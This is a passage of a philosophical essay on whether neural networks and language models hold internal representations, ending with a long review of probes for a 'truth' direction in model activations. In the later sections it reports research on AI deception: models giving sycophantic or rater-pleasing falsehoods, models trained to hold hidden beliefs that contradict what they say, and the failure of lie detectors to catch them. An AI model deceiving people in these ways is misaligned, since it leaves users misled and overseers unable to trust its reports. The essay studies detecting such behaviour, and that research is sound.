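Yetman requires robust behaviour but not success, whereas on Shea's view correct representation helps to explain success and misrepresentation helps to explain failure. Suppose someone reliably gets lost because they hold a map of Toronto upside down, with its compass pointing the wrong way, and make only half of the right turns it indicates. Yetman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that they don't have a map. A map that is mostly wrong can also lead to success, for example if only the highways are correct and the driver stays on them. Since the results depend on how a system uses a representation, he sees no need for a condition about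 misrepresentation.

The upside-down map is good evidence that a representation can lead to failure, but this is a problem only for a theory that requires success every time. On Shea's theory, past success can give a state its content, and a system can then misuse that state. The Toronto map also gets its content from the people who made it, and a state inside a network has no such makers. Suppose a network learned to navigate with later layers that had always treated a certain state as a sign to turn left. We would have little reason to say that the state meant "right" and that the network had been misreading it.

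The firing pin is also a problem for the four conditions, which seem to make it a representation unless something in them excludes it. The pin carries information about the trigger, the gun can exploit the dependence, and the pin plays a mechanistic role in making the gun fire when someone pulls the trigger. The gun does this robustly, in rain or cold and at any angle. Yetman allows any organised physical thing to count as a system, and he presents the conditions as jointly sufficient.

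The best candidate is his explanation of exploitability, which requires the system's behaviour to depend on the state "in a content-relevant way". The pin meets this requirement if it only means that the gun fires when the trigger moves. On a stricter reading, a state should affect different tasks in the different ways its content would lead us to expect, and the pin fails because it has only one effect. The direction for French would have to do more than switch the model's answers into French to meet the stricter requirement.

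## Comparing explanations that use no representations

A state could pass all the tests so far and still not count as a representation, if we can explain the system's behaviour just as well without referring to content. Philosophers have proposed such explanations for brains and machines in general, and critics of language models have proposed others based on memorisation or word statistics.

### The steam-engine governor

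A steam engine speeds up when its load drops. James Watt's governor keeps the speed constant without any calculation. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing upwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. Another way to control the speed would be to repeatedly measure it, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to open or close the valve, and make the adjustment.

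In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that minds may be more like this governor than like digital computers. He described the angle of the arms, θ, with the equation

d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*,

where ω is the engine's speed, *n* depends on the gearing, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction in the hinges. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve, and therefore with θ. The two equations are coupled, since each contains the other's variable.

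At a constant speed, the arms settle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). If the arms are half a metre long and *n* is 1, they hang at 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and at 57 degrees at 6. If the speed suddenly rises from 5 to 6, the arms stay at 38 degrees for a moment, and by the time they have risen, the valve has already begun to slow the engine.

Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed. He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations and that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation. Because of the lag, he thought there wasn't even a proper correlation. His main reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation to describe.

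Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that an explanation can rely on one thing standing in for another without using the word "representation". The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly. Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the linkage could use, and we don't understand the governor until we see this. The arms' angle lags behind the speed, but this only makes the angle briefly inaccurate. The mutual influence between angle and speed doesn't rule out representation either. A speedometer represents a car's speed even when the driver slows down after looking at it.

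Bechtel is right that van Gelder's reasons don't rule out the angle of the governor's arms as a representation. But Bechtel's own standard for representation is so low that a gun's firing pin would probably meet it. He accepts that the governor is a very simple case and that the more interesting disputes concern planning and reasoning about absent things.

The dynamical approach is also harder to apply to a language model. Two equations explain nearly everything the governor does, but a network's weights give equations with billions of terms. A competing dynamical explanation would have to describe the network with a few variables, and those variables might represent something. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port allowed that the states and trajectories of a dynamical system could be representations. Bechtel reports that they also grouped with older computational models any network that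 only passes signals forward from layer to layer. A transformer also passes signals forward in this way while it processes a token, although the text it writes becomes part of its next input.

### Information without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that brains are sensitive to information, but deny that this gives brain states any content. A tree's rings, for example, vary with its age, but they have no content about its age that could be true or false. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin call the task of explaining how content could arise from this kind of covariation the Hard Problem of Content. They think only people who have learned shared practices such as language have states with content, and that simpler minds work without it.

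In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin build on work by the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argued that a signal from one neuron could give the neuron receiving it little information beyond the fact that the sender is active, and none about the outside world. She still thought that whole organisms use meaningful information. Hutto and Myin agree with her about single neurons and apply her conclusion to all neural activity. They add that information isn't a substance that a brain could pick up, store and pass along. In their view, a brain only needs activity that varies with the right things in its surroundings and influences what the organism does.

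Miłkowski objects that philosophers solved the Hard Problem of Content decades ago, and that Hutto and Myin wrongly assume every solution treats information as covariation. Millikan's theory, for example, bases a representation's content on the conditions under which the system that uses it can do its job. Hutto and Myin know such theories, but think selection explains only what an organism's responses are aimed at. On their view, a frog's snap can be aimed at flies without anything in the frog representing that a fly is there.

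Those who explain the network without representations could say that BERT's state responded to "waltzes" in the way training had selected it to respond to verbs. This would describe the error precisely without placing a false statement inside the network, and correcting the state would have the same effect under this description. Someone who bases content on functions might reply that this is all they mean by misrepresentation. The two sides would then disagree mostly about how much the word "content" requires.

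Othello-GPT is harder to describe without content. When researchers changed a disc in its internal board, the network chose moves that suited the altered board rather than the actual game. To predict those moves, we have to say where the network treated each disc as being. Hutto and Myin could trace this behaviour to connections that held during training, but they would still have to specify the altered board, most obviously by describing what the network's internal state represents.

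### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan takes a less drastic position in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She accepts that scientists can treat a brain state as a representation, but denies that this assumes a special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and the content we give it depends on our practical purposes. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that talk of representations is a useful fiction.

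Egan's main example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision. Part of the visual system computes a mathematical function that picks out sharp changes in brightness, and we say that it detects edges. If we moved the same mechanism to a world where such changes came from shadows, we might say that it detected shadows, but it would still compute the same function. For Egan, the scientific theory consists of that function, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the facts about what normally varies with the states. Content is a "gloss" that connects the theory to what we originally wanted to know. In *Reply to Matthen*, Egan says that a theory of a cognitive capacity has to address such everyday concerns at some point, so the gloss is necessary even though it isn't part of the theory.

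Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes two conditions that Egan thinks content must meet to be part of the theory. Scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change in content is also a change in the system. A natural relation must also determine the content, rather than researchers' interests. Egan argues that content meets neither condition. A researcher could say that a brain area represents faces, or that it represents two dots above a curved line, and "faces" may just be easier for readers to understand.

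Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets them. On his account, the distinctions the brain can make and the information later stages can decode limit which contents a state could have. If the state's content changed, the brain would recognise faces less well or have to recognise them in a different way.

This is a good reason to think that researchers can't choose whatever content they like. They still have some choice, because "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" can both fit what a frog distinguishes and how it reacts. Egan could also include the facts about encoding and decoding in her theory without calling them content. But she combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content, which Mace and Roskies call an uneasy combination in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. In neural networks, researchers often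 find a vehicle only by looking for a content. For example, nobody would have picked out the plane containing the weekday circle without having weekdays in mind. Egan can reply that the plane was there all along and the content only helped researchers find it.

### Memorisation and look-up

One rival explanation is that language models look up their outputs in an enormous table of input-output pairs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives correct answers without calculation, but it has no entry for 13 × 12. According to Yetman, Bender and Koller claimed that a language model would need to memorise infinitely many pairs to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs. Bender and other colleagues later described language models as haphazardly stitching together sequences from their training data.

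A model cannot store a complete look-up table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A defender of the look-up explanation therefore has to say that the model stores only patterns from its training data, perhaps with some randomness in how it selects among them.

Yetman replies that some models succeed on inputs that can't have been in their tables. One of his cases is Othello-GPT, which still chose legal moves after training that left out a quarter of the possible games. In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the colour spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time.

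The model might have seen the real codes during training. Patel and Pavlick therefore shifted all the pairs systematically, so that each name had a new code but the colours kept the same distances and directions from one another. The model scored 36 per cent with the shifted codes, and 13 per cent when they paired names and codes at random. Memory of the real pairs can't explain why it did as well with the shifted codes as with the real ones, so it seems to have used the relations among the colours.

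Yetman also considers the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to a blurry copy of the web that has lost the exact words. He replies that compressing text into a form that helps with prediction is one way a model could acquire representations. This reply is fair, but his argument is weaker where he equates look-up with finite state automata, machines that can be in only a fixed number of states. He concludes that language models are either such automata, without representations, or more powerful machines that have them. But a system can be finite without working by look-up. A pocket calculator has a fixed number of possible states, yet it adds with an algorithm and doesn't store every sum.

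Success on new inputs rules out a table of whole inputs, but a network could still combine many small stored patterns, as Othello-GPT does with its local rules. Yetman doesn't think any behaviour proves the presence of a representation. He imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule like "take every second right turn", and we would have to look at how she did it to know which.

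An experiment that changed what a model stores provides stronger evidence against separate entries. Budding describes how researchers edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When asked about walking to the tower, the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. If each answer had its own entry in a table, changing one entry wouldn't have changed the directions too.

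### Sensitivity to statistics

Lisa Titus (2024) argues that systems like ChatGPT exploit statistics about which words occur together, and that this can produce behaviour that looks like a grasp of meaning when there is none. Yetman groups her with the defenders of look-up, but her view doesn't depend on it. Her explanation is more flexible than look-up, since a model that has learned how words pattern together can deal with a sentence nobody has written before.

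Saying that a language model exploits statistics doesn't explain how it predicts words. A model could get better at prediction by storing common phrases or by keeping track of who is where in a story, and it would be exploiting statistics either way. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river takes its particular course.

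So Titus's explanation competes with a representational one only if it describes how the model works inside. For instance, the explanation could be that a state depends on which names occur together, and that a city's real location makes no difference once those statistics are held fixed. Williams proposes experiments on capital cities that could test this. If the statistical account predicted the model's errors better, we would have a reason to prefer it. But the state could still represent facts about words, so this result would be evidence only against its having content about the world.

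### A network that adds modulo 113

One small network used both look-up and an algorithm. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a one-layer transformer that they had trained on addition modulo 113, in which 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers.

The network soon got the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. Thousands of training steps later, it began to get the other pairs right too. The researchers worked out how. For several frequencies *k*, it turned each number *a* into the waves cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113), which place *a* on a circle. It then combined the waves for the two numbers with identities such as

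cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

and gave each possible answer *c* a score that was roughly

Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

summed over the frequencies. Each cosine is 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, 37 scores 5 as the answer to 100 + 50, while 38 scores about −2. With only a frequency of 1, the score for 38 would have been 0.998, and a little noise could have led to the wrong answer.

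Yetman's test works on the finished networks, since new pairs distinguish the one that memorised from the one that calculates. During training it would have been misleading, because failure on new pairs didn't show that the network contained only a table of memorised answers. The trigonometric method was already developing while the network still failed on new pairs, and removing the method's frequencies increasingly harmed performance on the memorised pairs. The memorised answers faded later, partly because the training penalised large weights.

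It is less clear whether finding the algorithm also tells us what the states are about. The network could be tracking numbers, as we naturally say, but it could also be tracking positions on a 113-hour clock or turns of a wheel with 113 spokes. Even if its states do stand for numbers, the algorithm doesn't determine which ones. Suppose each token stood for twice its usual number, modulo 113, so that "1" stood for 2, "3" for 6 and "4" for 8. The network's answer that "1" plus "3" is "4" would still be correct, because 2 plus 6 is 8. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 works the same way, so 112 assignments fit all the training data and every step of the algorithm, and "1" means one only because people use the token that way.

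Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, describes Egan as distinguishing mathematical content, which concerns the function a mechanism computes, from cognitive content, which concerns the world. The adding network supports at least part of that distinction. To explain why its answers are right, we have to describe its states as standing in the relations of addition modulo 113, but we don't have to say that they are about hours or spokes, or even which number each token stands for. Matthen thinks Egan is wrong to dismiss cognitive content, and his objection is stronger for perception, where a system's states depend on what is around it, than for the adding network, which has contact only with its tokens.

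### Meaning in a practice of giving reasons

Someone could accept all these findings about algorithms and still deny that meaning is inside the network. Inferentialists, such as the philosopher Robert Brandom, hold that a claim gets its meaning from its place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. When an engineer says that a bridge is safe, for example, other people can ask why, point out what follows from the claim and hold the engineer responsible if the bridge collapses.

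*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this to language models. A model can produce the sentence "The bridge is safe", but people decide whether it is correct and are accountable for acting on it, and it counts as a reason only if they treat it as one. Fenoglio argues that this would remain true however capable the model became, because taking part in the practice depends on standing, not ability.

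Fenoglio considers experiments in which the researcher Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. Models sometimes reported the concept, but unreliably. Fenoglio argues that these experiments show only that an internal state caused a report. To make a commitment, he says, the model would have to be open to challenge and bear the consequences of being wrong. He thinks no behavioural evidence could establish this, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a standing.

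This is a plausible account of what people do with a model's sentences, but it doesn't follow that the states inside the model have no content. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's post, Carl Sachs mentions Huw Price's distinction between representations whose function is to vary with something in the environment and representations that have a role in a practice of inference. Eric Thomson, another commenter, calls it an obvious and serious error to assume that all content must depend on giving reasons. A rat never gives reasons, but the connections between its place cells can still mislead it about where the food is.

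The rat runs into the wall whether or not anyone assesses it. This counts against an inferentialist who says that calling the connections misleading is our assessment and that the rat isn't committed to anything. The inferentialist's argument is stronger for a model whose training depended on human raters, because the raters' practice of judging answers supplied the standard of correctness. Even then, after training, a state can cause the model to give an answer the raters would have rejected, with nobody there to judge it.

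### Defending the explanations without defining representation

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests asking what the concept of representation allows scientists to do. All of these disputes assume that we need to know what a representation is before we can judge explanations that use the concept, which Richmond thinks is a mistake. Philosophers notice that neuroscientists explain things in terms of representations, assume that such explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define the property.

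He answers that it helps them apply the structure of one subject to another. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. By treating some voltages as 1s and others as 0s, they can describe its circuits as logic gates, propose what each gate does and check whether the voltages change as logic predicts. The idea of representation helps them choose which models to try, describe the machine's causes and effects conveniently, and see which part of the machine should match which part of the model.

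Richmond's real example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. Researchers disagreed about one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, and framed the question as what the part represents. They settled on an irregularity in the moon's motion, which serves as a model of how the pin moves. Richmond says his argument doesn't depend on whether the mechanism represents the moon in a philosophically rigorous sense.

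The study of modular addition fits his account well. Once the researchers treated activations as positions on circles, they could work out what the next step should compute and which changes should damage it. The account would also explain why we gain nothing by calling a gun's firing pin a representation, since we already understand how the pin works without the idea. Like Egan, he needs no special relation, but he gives representational ideas a larger role in discovering and describing causes.

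It doesn't settle the claim about "waltzes", though, because a researcher's model can fit BERT's states well even when we have no reason to count a mismatch as BERT's error rather than the researcher's.

### What would favour each side

An artificial network's weights and arithmetic already give a complete account of its behavior without mentioning what its internal states represent. The completeness of such an account therefore can't show by itself that the network has no representations. To be evidence against them, the account would also have to be short enough to understand, and it would have to apply to cases it wasn't written to explain.

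One such case is a new task. If we say that Llama-3.1-8B has a running total of 14, we can predict and explain both its answer about months and its answer to an ordinary sum in the same way. An explanation that uses no representations would have to cover both without a separate rule for each. The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* objects that such explanations have so far not extended to any very sophisticated cognitive capacity. This is a reason to doubt that they can, but it doesn't rule it out.

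New errors are a better test, because two explanations of a system's success may predict different failures. If the taxi network mistakes one intersection for another, it should choose a turn that would be legal at the other intersection. An explanation based on a list of common turn sequences might instead predict the most frequent turn. Researchers could write down both predictions before running the network on new routes.

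Such a comparison won't always favour the representational account. One neuron in Othello-GPT follows a small rule that doesn't depend on who owned the discs. If nothing corrected that neuron, we could use its rule to predict exactly which discs the network would get wrong, whereas we would predict no errors if we assumed that the network represents the board.

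## A full assessment: does a language model represent truth?

A language model may say something false for reasons other than having the facts wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that one trained to please raters may give false answers the raters can't catch. If some state inside the model marked statements as true or false, researchers could compare that state with what the model says. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. The reasons might sound fine even if the model had relied on a candidate's race, and we would have to look inside the model to find out.

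The claim to test is that when a model reads a statement, one of its states represents the statement as true or false. This differs from the claim that the model represents the world, because a model could have an accurate record of which cities are in which countries, and use it to predict text, without ever marking the sentence "Paris is in France" as true. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions from each of the leading theories of representation, and one of their main examples is Othello-GPT. Even if they are right, a state that represents an Othello board doesn't mark any sentence as true, so the claim about truth needs its own evidence.

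### Early probes for truth

The usual vehicle is a direction in the activation at or near the statement's last token. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at earlier tokens can't depend on how the sentence ends.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B language model. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false), and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with the larger LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 69 and 97 per cent, depending on the topic and layer. Accuracy was highest for capitals, a topic that overlapped heavily with one of the training topics.

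Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that a simple linear probe was enough to separate true statements from false ones, and that the direction it found carried over to other topics and sentence structures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities with Llama-3.1-8B and found that linear probes were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards.

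All these probes learn from labels, so researchers can train them only on statements whose truth they already know. Burns and colleagues wanted to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", one of which must be right. A probe gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises

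(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe for giving both texts a probability of 0.5. That would give a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would give a loss of only 0.05. To stop the probe from just detecting the word "Yes", the researchers first subtracted the average activation for "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for "No" texts.

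Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. We would expect this if UnifiedQA still contained the right answers while imitating someone who got them wrong. But this is only a single case, because the misleading prompts barely affected most of the other models.

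### Sentences containing "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their copies of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of ordinary scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated statements. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53 and 60 per cent.

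A probe that detected nothing relevant would score about 50 per cent. A score of 37 per cent suggests that the probe often classified a statement and its negation the same way. It might have been responding to whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" are associated, even when the sentence was negated.

Contrast-consistent search did no better on simple statements and their negations. Its accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent, although its loss was close to zero. In the last layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and those with "not" an average of 0.04. Although subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent it, the probe had learned to detect negation, because doing so satisfies the formula as well as detecting truth does.

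Poulis and colleagues found that how well a truth probe handles negation depends on the layer. They scored probes by how often a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is always backwards. They trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B it scored close to 0, but in the middle layers it worked well. In the early layers, a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" accounted for more of the difference between true and false statements than one that doesn't reverse. By the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more.

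Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where negation should no longer have been a problem, so their choice of layers probably doesn't explain the difference in results. They also used an older model, a more complicated probe and different statements, and any of these could explain it.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search doesn't favour truth over other yes/no properties of questions. For any such property, such as having an even number of letters, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question with the property, and the reverse to all the others. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero. The property a real probe finds depends on which is easiest to find.

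They demonstrated this with film reviews that Burns and colleagues had used. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to chance. Many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and two other methods that use no labels gave similar results.

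In another version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, attributed to someone called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. On texts about companies, nearly half the probes still learned to predict her opinion.

The Alice results are more worrying than the banana results because Alice's opinions are as consistent as anyone's. To predict text, a model needs to track what other people believe, and a consistency test can't show whose beliefs a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods of this kind to have the same problem.

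### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they failed almost entirely at detecting sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55 on the same scale. In these lies, the model answered a science question and then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

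A probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that a failure to transfer shows only that a probe missed the general one. Their point about failures is fair, but finding a direction that works across all the data doesn't show that the network has a single mark for truth.

A made-up example with two dimensions shows why. Suppose true and false statements of fact sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers sit at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on the facts would read the first coordinate and could not detect sycophancy. A probe trained on both could add the two coordinates and get every case right, even if no part of the network combined them. Something like this may be true of sycophancy, but it is less plausible for the five kinds of statement,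 because a probe trained on one of them already works on the rest.

Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly from simple claims to longer ones. A probe trained on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's internal states did carry some information about the truth of those claims, but in a different form. Probes for one-step sums also did poorly on sums with two or three steps. The researchers didn't check whether the models could do those sums, so in some cases the model may not have contained a correct verdict for the probe to detect.

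### Changing the state

Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses its supposed marks for "true" and "false". They asked the model whether a statement was true, then altered its activations to replace one mark with the other. If this systematically made the model's answers worse, the model was using whatever they altered.

Even a complete reversal would not show what the model was using the state for. When someone has asked whether a statement is true, the model's state just before the answer might be preparing the word "True" rather than recording that the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues give a reason to check this. They found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original, while the directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned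 with one another.

A better test would use a task that depends on the fact without asking about it. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend the newspaper. This applies the earlier standard that a change should have effects that fit the content. The standard is harder to apply to truth than to grammar, because a deceptive person needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, and the same belief can lead them to make opposite statements.

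Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specialised truth directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the odds about 7 per cent worse, possibly because it mixed in features of sycophancy that have little to do with factual questions.

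These effects were small, and smallest when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The specialised directions mostly strengthened answers the model was already likely to give. This is some evidence that the model uses them, but much weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board. The evidence that the model uses a direction is weakest for the general one, which best fits the phrase "represents truth".

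### Truth, common opinion or a reliable writer

Researchers can label only uncontroversial statements, and on those, truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list some, including being commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. They also noticed that Azaria and Mitchell labelled as true the statement that humans have five senses, which many people say but which isn't clearly right. A probe that tracked common opinion would match that label and be scored as correct.

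Ying and colleagues' results suggest that the state is about something broader than truth. One of their fictional facts is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which is correct only as a statement about the novel. They label ethical examples such as "I told the jury the correct information" by whether the behaviour is right, since nobody can say whether the unnamed speaker told the jury anything. If a probe for facts also works on sentences like these, it may be detecting whether a sentence is acceptable, or something else that true statements and decent behaviour share.

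In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and the researchers counted the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked whether the model did what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The actual scores were around 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

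The way language models are trained gives some reason to expect a state that is about the writer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer that learned to separate true statements from false ones. True statements in its training text tended to occur with other true ones, and false with false, so telling them apart helped it predict what came next. They found a similar pattern in pretrained models.

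Suppose a writer begins a text by saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model predicting what the same writer will say about Canada's capital should now give "Toronto" a higher probability than usual. A state that helps with this might represent how reliable the writer is, and assessing the claim about Sydney might be only a step towards that. On theories that derive a state's function from its training, representing a writer as unreliable and representing a sentence as false have different conditions for error. If a careless writer happens to name Canada's capital correctly, a state that represents the writer as unreliable is still correct, but one that represents the sentence as false is not.

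Later training on people's ratings could give the state a closer connection to truth, at least where the raters are right.

### What a sincere mistake would look like

A model might say that bats are blind, which is a myth. If it is only repeating what people say, its truth state should mark the sentence as false. If it is sincerely mistaken, the state should mark "Bats are blind" as true and "Bats can see" as false, however we phrase them. The mistake should also show up when nobody has asked about bats' sight. For example, a bat in a story the model writes might fail to notice a silent light. Correcting the state should then change both the story and the answer.

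Another possibility is that the state represents common opinion. The state would then be correct to mark "Bats are blind" as true, since many people believe it. To rule this out, we need a falsehood that the model accepts and most people don't.

Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief when it stably gives a wrong answer, and that it makes different judgments at different times when its answer varies with the prompt. Stability is a sensible place to start, but a model could also stably repeat a popular myth because training rewarded repeating it.

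Probes trained on true labels are poorly suited to finding a model's sincere mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with the example of an uncle whose stock advice is always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing the advice, but those forecasts aren't what the uncle believes. Similarly, if a model had systematically false beliefs on some topic, a probe trained to match the truth could learn to reverse them, and its accuracy would hide the mistakes.

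Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested the opposite case, in which a model's words are false but its belief is right, or at least different. He trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, four lie detectors had worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Detecting lies isn't quite the same as detecting truth, but an internal state that represents truth was supposed to be most useful in cases like these.

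### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works on different subjects.
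- *Use*: the model relies on it in the way it would rely on a belief.

They chose accuracy over reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after being trained on much of the internet. They also think no single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate but not coherent, while Burns and colleagues looked for coherence and often found something other than truth.

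The newer results give the strongest evidence for accuracy on simple facts. The evidence for coherence has also improved, since probes in the middle layers can handle "not" and two facts joined by "and". Uniformity is less clear. Herrmann and Levinstein want a method that reads beliefs on subjects it wasn't trained on, and Ying and colleagues got good results on sycophancy only by training on it. But Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a state that moves between layers, provided we could predict where to look. Of the four criteria, use still has the least support.

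They consider Harding's requirement of possible misrepresentation redundant, because a representation of truth could obviously give a statement the wrong value. This is right if we already know that the state represents truth. If it might instead represent common opinion, we don't yet know which of the values it gives are wrong.

In 2024 they also argued for looking inside models because behaviour offered too little evidence. A model produces only text, and we can't pay it to bet honestly. Later work by Smolin and Wilder suggests that behaviour is more useful than it seemed. They used a statistical model to infer a single number for each case. For the most capable language models, that number also predicted decisions in kinds of question and subject areas they had left out when fitting the statistical model. The probabilities the language models stated were fairly good measures of the number.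 It may be a better guide to a capable model's beliefs than any truth probe so far, but we can't tell from it which internal state, if any, carries the belief.

### Reading whole thoughts

Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. He argues that finding the concepts active in a model isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants one to start.

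His central challenge is to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

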